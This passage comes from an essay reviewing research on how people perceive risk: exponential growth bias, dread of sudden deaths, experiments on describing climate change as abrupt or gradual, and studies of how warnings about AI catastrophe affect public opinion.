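| 24 | 64 | 15 |
| 36 | 512 | 22 |

People tend to underestimate compounding growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. The errors were larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their answers.

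Later researchers had more success correcting the error. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading rapidly, and published them as *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). Participants tended to think cases were growing linearly. Instructions designed to prevent this mistake improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing.

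The doubling time never changed, so the person who predicted 15 and sees 64 is surprised because the forecast was too low, not because growth broke from its trend. That person may well conclude, however, that something extraordinary happened in the second year. Exponential growth bias could thus make people complacent at first and later lead them to believe in a sudden leap.

People can also overestimate growth, because real growth eventually slows down. If the example counted infected people in a town of 100, the number could not reach 512 in the third year. Telling people that a process is exponential corrects their forecast only while the doubling continues. To judge how long that will be, they need evidence about what could stop it.

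### Dread and the deaths after September 2001

People also react differently to the same number of deaths depending on whether the deaths happen all at once or separately. Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for a danger that could kill many people at once and feels uncontrollable.

The idea comes from a line of research that the psychologist Paul Slovic helped to found, in which people rate many hazards on a set of scales and researchers look for patterns. In 1978, Slovic and his colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. On one scale, they rated whether a hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. On others, they rated how new it was, how much control people had over it, and whether death followed immediately or later. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) revisited the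 study almost forty years later in *What makes risk acceptable?*, and *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* describes another replication, with an updated list of 24 activities.

The nine scales overlapped so much that two broad dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards. In a 1987 review of this research, Slovic called them "dread" and "unknown". Hazards such as nuclear weapons score high on dread because people see them as uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. A hazard scores high on the unknown dimension if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. The unknown dimension was less closely linked to these views, but a delay in a hazard's effects can still be part of what makes it disturbing.

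These ratings cannot isolate the effect of suddenness, because nuclear power differs from bicycles in who controls it and how well people understand it, as well as in how many people one accident could kill.

The best-known evidence that dread affects behaviour is from the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argued that many Americans were afraid to fly and drove instead, which is more dangerous. By one estimate he cites, driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. Airline travel was 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstates, which carry many long journeys, was up 5.2 percent in the last three months of the year, compared with 1 percent before the attacks.

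Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes over the next twelve months with the average for 1996–2000, after a small adjustment for 2001. He found 1,505 more than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

Other researchers disputed this estimate. A team led by Su checked the figures in 2009 and found no unusual increase in driving, according to Ayton, Murray and Hampton's *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (2019). American mileage had been rising by about 2.9 percent a year for decades, and it rose at the same rate in the last three months of 2001. Su's team found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse.

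Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with data for each state. In the months after the attacks, monthly driving per inhabitant was 27 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 10 miles in the previous five years. Road deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most, and nearness to New York did not predict the increase. This supports the claim that people switched from planes to cars, although the total of 1,595 extra road deaths depends on the choice of baseline. Gigerenzer called the total an estimate and said he could not rule out every other explanation.

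The effect also depends on what alternatives people have. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6 percent more bicycle journeys. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed.

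Terrorist attacks are deliberate and heavily televised as well as sudden, which complicates the comparison with slower dangers. Still, Gigerenzer cites an estimate that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and few people avoid hospitals for that reason.

### Whether it is rational to dread sudden losses

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that reacting more strongly to a hundred deaths in a day than to a hundred deaths over ten years is rational rather than a bias, because sudden deaths do more damage to a population over time.

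They begin with a simplified population of 40, with ten people in each of four age groups: children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. In each generation, the elderly die, everyone else moves up a group, and each young adult has one child. In one scenario a disaster kills five young adults at once, and in the other a disease kills one young adult in each of five generations. The population then changes as follows.

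| Generation | Population after the disaster | Population with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

Both populations end at 30, but the one hit by the disaster gets there sooner. The differences between the columns add up to 20 more units of life lost in the disaster population, where one unit is one person alive for one generation.

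Bodemer and colleagues found much the same in larger simulations. In a group of 160 people, the sudden event killed half of one age group, and the slow one killed the same number over ten years. The group usually lost more years of life in the sudden event, especially when it killed children or young adults. When it killed older people, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. In a simulation based on the US population, the sudden event caused a greater loss whichever age group it hit.

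This argument has a weakness that matters for warnings about AI. The sudden and slow events begin at the same time, so deaths from the sudden event come earlier on average. In the simplified population, each killing removes one unit of life from its own generation and two from every later one. If the disease had started two generations before the disaster and ended two generations after it, the losses would have been equal in the long run. The comparison therefore shows that earlier deaths are worse for a population, but gives little reason to think that abruptness itself is worse.

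McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, offer a better argument. They criticise Bodemer and colleagues for counting years of life, when evolution depends on how fast the carriers of a gene multiply. For something that grows by multiplication, one large loss does more harm than many small ones. A group with no births that loses 5 percent of its members every year for ten years ends with 60 percent of them. Another such group that loses half its members in one year and none in the other nine ends with 50 percent, although its average yearly death rate is also 5 percent.

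McNamara and colleagues calculate how much more weight natural selection gives to the shared risk. If a catastrophe kills a proportion *p* of the carriers of a gene, its death rate counts as if it were multiplied by

α = −log(1 − *p*) / *p*

where log is the natural logarithm. If 10 percent die at once, α is about 1.05, so the catastrophe is only slightly worse than separate deaths at the same rate. If 60 percent die, α is about 1.5, and at 99 percent it is about 4.7. As the proportion approaches everyone, α grows without limit, because no one would be left to rebuild the population.

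The formula justifies fear of catastrophes that would kill a large share of one's group, but even a terrible plane crash kills a tiny share of a modern population. McNamara and colleagues say that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense unless a person is travelling with a large share of their close relatives. They suggest that people inherited a fear that was useful when one storm could kill most of a family. They tested this theory with mathematics, not with people.

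Fear does not seem to grow as the formula would require. *The Risks We Dread*, by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, proposes that people are most sensitive to dangers that could kill about as many people as they know personally. Bodemer and colleagues report its main result, that fear was greatest for risks that kill around 100 people and did not increase beyond that. If so, people may overreact to a plane crash and react too weakly to something that could kill billions.

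People also have a practical reason to fear sudden losses. If a danger kills ten people a year for ten years, others have nine years to find the cause and save some of the later victims, but they have no such chance if all hundred die on the first day. The extra time helps only if people use it, though, and the Twitter data suggest that they can get used to a harm within about five years.

None of these arguments makes a sudden disaster more probable. They only give reasons to care more about one if it happens.

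### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these experiments and simulations was about AI, and some findings will carry over to it better than others. Exponential growth bias is the most likely to, because people made the error with bare series of numbers. If some measure of AI ability doubled every four months, readers would probably underestimate its growth too. However, most people don't follow AI through numbers. They try a chatbot, ignore it for a year and try a newer one, and no study described here shows what trend they infer from that.

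Reports about AI closely parallel the lake experiments. A journalist can write that a system's score on a medical exam rose from 52 to 61 percent, or that it has passed an exam it used to fail. Both statements can be true of the same system, but the second may make readers think that its ability changed overnight. Researchers would have to measure abilities directly to learn whether some really do jump. To test the effect of the wording, they could show people the same ten years of scores in either form, then ask separately how fast the change was, how much it mattered and what they expected next. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the pass-or-fail version would seem more sudden and more important, but they may not fully apply here because an exam score does not have the emotional pull of a frozen lake.

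The five-year figure for shifting baselines should not be applied to AI, because everyone feels the weather every season, while people differ greatly in how often they use AI and for what. People may well get used to new AI abilities faster than to new temperatures, but the Twitter data cannot show that. Some technologies stop being remarkable because they turn out to be harmless, so getting used to new abilities would not always be a mistake.

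Research on dread applies most directly to stories in which AI kills many people at once, and much less to gradual disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. Bodemer and colleagues compared equal numbers of deaths, and McNamara and colleagues compared death rates, so neither model applies to a comparison between a sudden massacre and a slow loss of control.

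## Experiments that describe climate change as abrupt or gradual

The lake experiments varied how a graph showed a past trend. Other researchers have described future warming to people in words, as either steady or abrupt, which is closer to how people warn each other about AI.

Most of these studies are about tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. For example, enough warming and drought could turn the Amazon rainforest into grassland. In 2008 the climate scientist Tim Lenton and his colleagues wrote that "smooth projections of global change" might lull society into a false sense of security. If they were right, people who learn about tipping points should become more worried. Other scholars, including the geographer Mike Hulme, thought such warnings would make people feel helpless.

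### Abrupt, steady or neither

In June and July 2020, Felix Formanski and five colleagues tested both predictions in a preregistered online experiment in Germany, which they published as *Tipping points ahead?*. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 381 participants remained.

One group read that if emissions stayed at their current level, "there will be abrupt changes in the global climate" once warming passed certain thresholds. Another read that there would be "a constant increase in global temperatures". Both groups then watched a line move across a temperature chart, which curved upwards for the abrupt group and ran straight for the steady group. A third group read about climate change without learning what path it would take, and a fourth read nothing.

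All three texts contained the same warning that the changes might be more than civilisation and nature could adapt to. The abrupt and steady texts therefore differed in how the change would happen but not in how bad it could be. Few other studies of sudden-change messages separate the two so clearly.

The table gives each group's average answers on 7-point scales.

| What participants rated | Abrupt | Steady | No path given | No message |
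|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of abrupt climate change | 5.57 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 4.79 |
| Overall risk of climate change | 5.67 | 5.64 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Whether it harms many people at once (7) or one at a time (1) | 2.84 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Control over the consequences if emissions do not fall | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| Negative feelings about climate change | 6.36 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 6.24 |

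Compared with the steady message, the abrupt message raised people's estimates of how likely abrupt change was by about half a standard deviation. But it made no detectable difference to how risky they thought climate change was. The Bayes factor was about 81 in favour of no effect on perceived risk, which is strong evidence that there was none.

This result counts against a simple version of the claim that sudden-change narratives distort. On average, readers did not conclude that a more abrupt danger was also deadlier or harder to control. Even after reading about abrupt changes, they thought of climate change as harming people one at a time.

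The steady message did not make people complacent either. Those who read it rated the risk as high as people who had read nothing did, and thought abrupt change just as likely.

The study could still have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Based on the published averages, the difference in perceived risk between the abrupt and steady groups is about 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.33.

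### Helplessness and donations

The researchers also measured efficacy beliefs, which are people's beliefs about whether an action would work and whether they can take it. For example, they asked participants whether their own actions would help solve the climate crisis and whether people could prevent its consequences by acting together. The four groups did not differ significantly on either kind of question, so the researchers found no evidence that the abrupt message made people feel helpless.

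Participants could also enter a draw for a €50 voucher and decide how much of it to give to an environmental organisation if they won. People who had read either the abrupt or the steady message pledged about €7 more on average than people who had read nothing, with no difference between the two messages.

The donation result is weaker evidence than the risk result. It was an exploratory part of the study, and the overall difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. The group that read about climate change without being told what path warming would take did not differ significantly from any other group, so the study can't show whether people gave more because they learned the path or just because they had read about climate change.

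### Who took part and what they saw

About 65 percent of the participants were in their twenties and 69 percent were women. Many came through social media groups and mailing lists. They already rated the risk at 5.6 out of 7 on average, so there was little room for any message to worry them more. The study also followed months of news about exponential growth in COVID-19 cases, which may have made participants readier than usual to imagine sudden change, whichever text they read.

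The materials were also abstract. They named no ice sheet or forest and gave no dates, and participants in the abrupt group saw a smooth curve rather than a jump. A reader could easily accept that "abrupt changes" were likely without picturing a specific event. A warning about AI that describes a takeover hour by hour is much more concrete.

The abrupt text also expressed more certainty than the science supports, stating without qualification that abrupt changes would follow once warming passed certain thresholds. The researchers left out the uncertainty to keep the experiment simple, and they advise communicators not to do the same. Some readers may have become more confident that abrupt change was coming than the evidence justified, even though their view of the overall risk stayed the same.

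### A small effect in Norway

A larger experiment did find an effect on concern. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) asked 851 Norwegian adults how concerned they were about climate change, had them read a text for two or three minutes, and then asked again. About half read about tipping points, and the rest read general information about climate change.

Concern rose among those who read about tipping points but not among the others. Afterwards the tipping-point group was more concerned by 0.14 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of that group were more concerned than the average person in the other group. Much of the change came from people who went from agreeing that they were concerned to agreeing completely.

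The two experiments are consistent, because an effect of 0.14 is well within the range that the German results allow. Together they suggest that a short text about tipping points has little or no effect on concern.

The Norwegian result also can't show that suddenness caused the increase, because the tipping-point text covered irreversible change and domino effects as well as abruptness, and the comparison text didn't explicitly describe climate change as gradual. Nadeau and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about losing something permanently than about losing it quickly. Before reading anything, 153 participants tried to give an example of a tipping point. Forty-six mentioned that the change would be hard or impossible to reverse, but only eight mentioned that it would be abrupt or nonlinear. These answers show what people associate with the term, but the researchers say more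 research is needed to learn what worries them.

Only 13 percent of participants could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point, and 52 percent said they knew little or nothing about the idea. Three minutes of reading may not be enough for people to learn an unfamiliar idea and work out what it means for them.

Games may teach the idea better. One research team had participants at a climate conference play a simulated negotiation about tipping points. Nadeau and colleagues report that the measurements showed no significant effect, possibly because the players were already very concerned, but that the team's qualitative analysis suggested their concern had grown.

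### Doubts among the British public

The best evidence that tipping points make people feel helpless comes from *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023), a representative survey of 1,773 people in Britain. Bellamy asked them how effectively humanity would respond to climate change in general and to tipping points in particular.

| Expected response | Climate change in general | Tipping points |
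|---|---|---|
| Effective | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

People were less confident about tipping points. Bellamy sees this as consistent with a 2011 study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, in which the subject made people fatalistic. Respondents often described tipping points in terms of helplessness and the collapse of society. But in the British survey, the share of people who expected an ineffective response was only about three percentage points higher for tipping points, while the share who did not know was five points higher. The drop in confidence therefore reflected uncertainty more than pessimism.

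The survey also did not test the effect of a message, because the same people judged two different problems. They may have been right that tipping points are harder to deal with. Despite their doubts, most supported each of the six responses in the survey, from energy efficiency (83 percent) to solar geoengineering (56 percent), which would cool the planet artificially.

This also explains how the British and German results can both be right. Formanski's team asked what people could do about the climate crisis as a whole, while Bellamy asked about tipping points themselves. A person can doubt that anyone could stop an ice sheet from melting and still think cutting emissions is worthwhile.

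### A disaster film with the opposite result

The 2004 Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* gave researchers a chance to study a far more dramatic message long before these experiments. In the film, an Atlantic Ocean current shuts down and the northern hemisphere rapidly freezes.

Bellamy describes a study of 404 people who went to see the film. They became more concerned about climate change but came to think that abrupt changes were less likely and further away. According to *Tipping points ahead?*, studies in the United States and elsewhere also found that the film raised concern. Viewers tended to see the climate as less stable after watching it. Follow-up studies gave inconsistent results.

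The German text had the opposite effect, making abrupt change seem more likely without increasing concern. A belief that abrupt change was likely was therefore probably not what made the cinema audience more concerned. The film also had sympathetic characters, expensive special effects and massive destruction, and nobody made a gradual version for comparison. Its effect is evidence that a disaster story can increase concern, but not that suddenness does.

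The fall in perceived likelihood matters for anyone who writes fiction about AI. Viewers may have found the film's freeze so far-fetched that they also became more sceptical of real research on abrupt change. They were right to doubt the film's timetable, but whether the Atlantic current is weakening is a serious scientific question. The film seems to have taught the public little about this. Almost twenty years later, only about 20 percent of respondents in Bellamy's survey had heard that the current might slow down.

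### The case against talking about tipping points

Some climate researchers now want their colleagues to use the term "tipping point" much less. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) make three main criticisms of it in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*.

One criticism of the term "tipping point" is that it is too vague. Scientists first used it for changes that are abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying, but many of the standard examples lack at least one of these features. The loss of an ice sheet, for example, is self-amplifying and irreversible but can take many centuries. Researchers have also applied the term to electric cars, migration and food waste. Even the word "point" can mislead. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic current somewhere between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming. In some climate models, the current collapses in one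 run but not in another with the same emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

Their second criticism is that tipping points create urgency without giving people much to act on. Governments tend to change policy after an obvious crisis, such as a flood, but most tipping points are hard to recognise even while they are happening. Kopp said in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, reprinted from Grist, that scientists will never announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

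The last criticism is that talk of tipping points could damage scientists' credibility. Governments chose 1.5°C of warming as a policy target, but journalists and even some scientists write about "the 1.5°C tipping point". If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Kopp and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

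They would prefer scientists to talk about "potential surprises", which does not imply a known threshold, and to distinguish unlikely outcomes from those whose likelihood nobody knows.

### How tipping-point researchers replied

Lenton told Grist that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. He worried that readers might think tipping points did not exist, and said that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risks. His experience is not strong evidence about the public, but the critics have little direct evidence either. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined whether talk of tipping points leads to action. The German experiment, which they cite, found no drop in efficacy beliefs.

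Other researchers largely accept the criticism about definitions. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, warn that the subject could fall out of favour like catastrophe theory, a mathematical fashion of the 1970s that declined after people applied it too loosely. Under their proposed new definition, a system tips when a change feeds on itself, grows out of proportion to its cause, and leaves the system behaving differently for a long time.

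This definition doesn't require abruptness. Börner and Dijkstra point out that a tipping event can look slow and gradual, and that a sudden change may be only a direct response to a sudden push. So a story about tipping is not always a discontinuity narrative, although most readers probably take it for one.

Researchers also dispute the claim that tipping points are of little use to policymakers. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, note that some economists recommended letting the world warm by 3°C because they assumed that tipping was very unlikely. If it is more likely than that, the same kind of calculation supports a limit of 1.5°C. This argument is about the best policy and doesn't depend on whether the term frightens anyone. The Global Tipping Points report goes further, arguing that governments can't deal with the risk just by speeding up their existing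 climate policies. Kopp and colleagues disagree, arguing that for most tipping points the only options beyond faster emissions cuts are emergency measures such as geoengineering. They would include the risk in ordinary planning, as some coastal planners already do with the possible collapse of ice sheets.

Climate science partly answers the worry about an uneventful threshold. Ritchie (2025) explains that the climate can pass a threshold for a short time without tipping. Börner and Dijkstra add that tipping can come long after the threshold is passed. A quiet year above 1.5°C would therefore be weak evidence about whether the danger was real. But this is of little help to people who have learned to expect a disaster at exactly 1.5°C. Communicators would have to explain before the world passes the threshold that tipping may be delayed, because afterwards the explanation would sound like an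 excuse.

### How people understand the word "abrupt"

Even a careful scientist can mislead people about speed, because some words mean something different in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls a change abrupt if it is much faster than the usual changes in a system's history. An abrupt change in an ice sheet could therefore still take centuries.

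*An Up-HILL Battle*, a July 2026 preprint by Macneill, Martin and colleagues, studied how people understand terms such as "abrupt". The researchers ran four focus groups with 29 employees of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Participants wrote down what each term meant to them. For "abrupt", "sudden" came up 26 times and "unexpected" 10 times. Some thought "abrupt" meant a sudden stop, like a driver hitting the brakes.

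In another exercise, eight small teams of participants tried to match scientific definitions of six terms with their dictionary definitions, without seeing the terms themselves. They found this difficult, and no team matched more than four of the six pairs. Only one team matched the two definitions of "collapse". The scientific one, taken from a Met Office article about tipping points, was "a very weak state", and people in every focus group objected to it. No team matched the definitions of "shutdown". Some people associated that word with switching off a computer, which is quick and easy to undo, while one associated it with the slow failure of a vital organ.

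Macneill and colleagues used the results, together with earlier discussions with scientists and government officials, to write a glossary. It recommends the following changes.

| Common term | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | "Self-accelerating change" in most cases | People think "abrupt" means sudden |
| High-impact, low-likelihood events | "High-Impact Climate Possibilities" | Officials misread "low likelihood", and the probability is often unknown |
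| Irreversible | Keep it, but give a timescale, or use "hard to reverse" | People think it means forever |
| Tipping point | "Earth system tipping point" | It separates physical changes from social ones |
| Collapse, shutdown | Avoid both and describe the change | They have no agreed scientific meaning |

The focus groups were small and made up of volunteers from an organisation that studies the weather and climate, including several scientists. If they misunderstood the terms, other people may do worse, but a news article would provide context that the participants didn't have. Macneill and colleagues have not yet tested whether the public understands the new terms better. "Self-accelerating change" describes the mechanism more accurately, but some readers may find it just as alarming or harder to follow.

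These findings also cast doubt on what participants in the German experiment learned. They rated the likelihood of "abrupt changes in the climate system", but the text never explained how fast "abrupt" was. If they understood the word as the Met Office employees did, some of them may have come to expect sudden events, although the scientific evidence was about changes over decades or centuries. The experiment could not detect this distortion because it measured only how likely they thought abrupt change was.

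### What carries over to AI

The German experiment's main lesson for AI is that studies of warnings need to measure beliefs about the speed of a danger separately from concern about it. The abrupt message changed how fast participants thought climate change would happen without changing how worried they were. An experimenter who measured only one of these would have concluded either that the message worked or that nobody had taken it in, depending on which one they chose.

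The lack of an effect on concern may not carry over to AI. Most people have heard about climate change for years, and their opinions often follow their politics and values. Bellamy found that people with egalitarian views, who oppose fixed social hierarchies, were more likely than others to think that the world would cross tipping points and that these were a serious threat. A two-minute text can't do much to change opinions this settled. People who have not yet made up their minds about AI might respond more strongly to a message, whether it describes sudden or gradual change.

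The German texts also implied a remedy that most readers know, cutting emissions, because they described what would happen if emissions did not fall. There is no equally familiar remedy for the risks of AI, so a warning of sudden disaster could leave people feeling more helpless than the climate message did.

Climate and AI thresholds also differ. Temperature has an agreed scale, and a tipping point, if it exists, is a physical property of an ice sheet or an ocean current. There is no such scale for "human-level AI", so people can disagree about whether a system has reached it. A forecaster who warns of disaster at that threshold could lose credibility if most people think AI has passed it without incident. But the forecaster could also keep moving the threshold, which is much harder to do with a temperature.

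The problem with the word "abrupt" probably carries over to AI, since writers on that subject also use everyday words in special senses. For example, I. J. Good's premises for an "intelligence explosion" left open how long each round of redesign would take. "Self-accelerating change" would describe the mechanism he proposed without implying that it would happen instantly.

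## Experiments on warnings about AI

The German climate experiment compared a sudden and a steady version of the same danger and found no difference in perceived risk. Experiments on AI have mostly made other comparisons, such as between warnings of extinction and warnings about lost jobs, or between a warning and no message. They provide fairly good evidence on whether talk of catastrophe makes people worry less about other things, but only weak evidence on the effect of suddenness.

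### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics argue that such warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis. If it is true, stories of AI catastrophe have a downside even when they are accurate.

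In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI's threats to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

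The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the paper reports no such result.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
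| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it.

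The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result in the table that supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses.

Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a true drop of 0.42 is unlikely among people like those in Study 3. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a drop among British readers remains possible.

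A survey for the website Clearer Thinking also counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI (*Study Report*). People who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Strict competition between worries would produce the opposite pattern, but the survey doesn't show how a new warning would affect people's concerns.

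Hoes and Gilardi tested a narrow form of the hypothesis that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, because they asked people directly about those harms. Someone who has just read about extinction may still call deepfakes a serious problem when asked, yet think about them less often for the rest of the week. To detect that, researchers would have to measure salience by asking people which problems matter most, without giving them a list that mentions AI.

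Even if ordinary readers aren't distracted, campaigners and officials could be, because they have limited time and money. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew this distinction when he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the evidence didn't support the claim about campaigners and officials either, since groups worried about AI safety and groups worried about AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work. This is one informed observer's judgment, and experiments on headlines can't settle whether it is right.

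Participants in Study 3 thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones but, oddly, rated the impact of the two about equally. Either a ten-point scale leaves too little room above "very bad", or people don't distinguish much between a serious social problem and the end of humanity. The second explanation is plausible because, in the research on dread, fear stopped rising at around 100 deaths.

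### How far a single warning changes opinion

Longer texts can change broader judgments about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published pieces about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. One excerpt combined speed, severity and nearness in two sentences that described AI progress as "rapid and unpredictable", compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons and warned that the clock was ticking.

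After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The evidence favoured no change, by a factor of 7, in beliefs about whether AI would replace human workers. The result on losing control of AI, which is central to most takeover stories, was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues compared the same readers' answers before and after the packet, without a control group. Their result for AI's effect on society is firmer than the one for safety testing because they asked an identical question about it both times. For safety testing, they asked different questions before and after, in the same order for every reader, so some of the change may have come from the questions.

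In the main part of their study, which was about wording, another 718 people read explanatory texts about AI. Some of the texts described AI in human terms, for example by referring to how models "think", but this made little or no difference to readers' views. A dramatic style may therefore matter less than what a warning claims, although the researchers point out that small effects could build up over years of reading.

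Warnings about AI can change opinions even when they describe mostly everyday harms. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, some read one on its benefits, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. The risks were mostly everyday ones, such as students never learning to write properly. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.80 on a 7-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

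Those differences may be somewhat too large or too small, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply the same rule to the control group. The people who remained in the article groups may have been more attentive to begin with.

A single sentence about human extinction had much less effect. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues told some participants that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of these participants, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such message. The two experiments asked different questions, and ChatGPT was released between them, so the contrast is weak evidence on whether extinction is a less persuasive subject than education. It does suggest that researchers testing the effect of a story should show participants more than one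 sentence of it.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harm. Concern rose after every story. So if an experiment tested only a story of sudden takeover and concern rose, that would be almost no evidence that the suddenness caused the increase.

### An evening at Harvard

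The largest changes in the estimated probability of catastrophe come from a study with one of the weakest designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

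Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answers, and those who had known least about the subject changed theirs most.

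| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The figure for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it is not evidence of a trend.

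People with little prior knowledge also gained the most confidence in their estimates, about 0.8 of a step on a five-step scale. This would be a distortion if the added confidence were unfounded, and an hour is a short time to become surer about the chance of human extinction. But they may have had good reasons, since they had just heard arguments and replies that were new to them.

No one can show that their new estimates were wrong, either. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. That survey did not ask researchers to assume largely unimpeded development, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

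The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and already put the risk at about even odds. The study had no control group, and people who answer a survey minutes after a speech may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. Its results are best read as a record of how one interested audience responded that evening.

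### Which warnings people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would be most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

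Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

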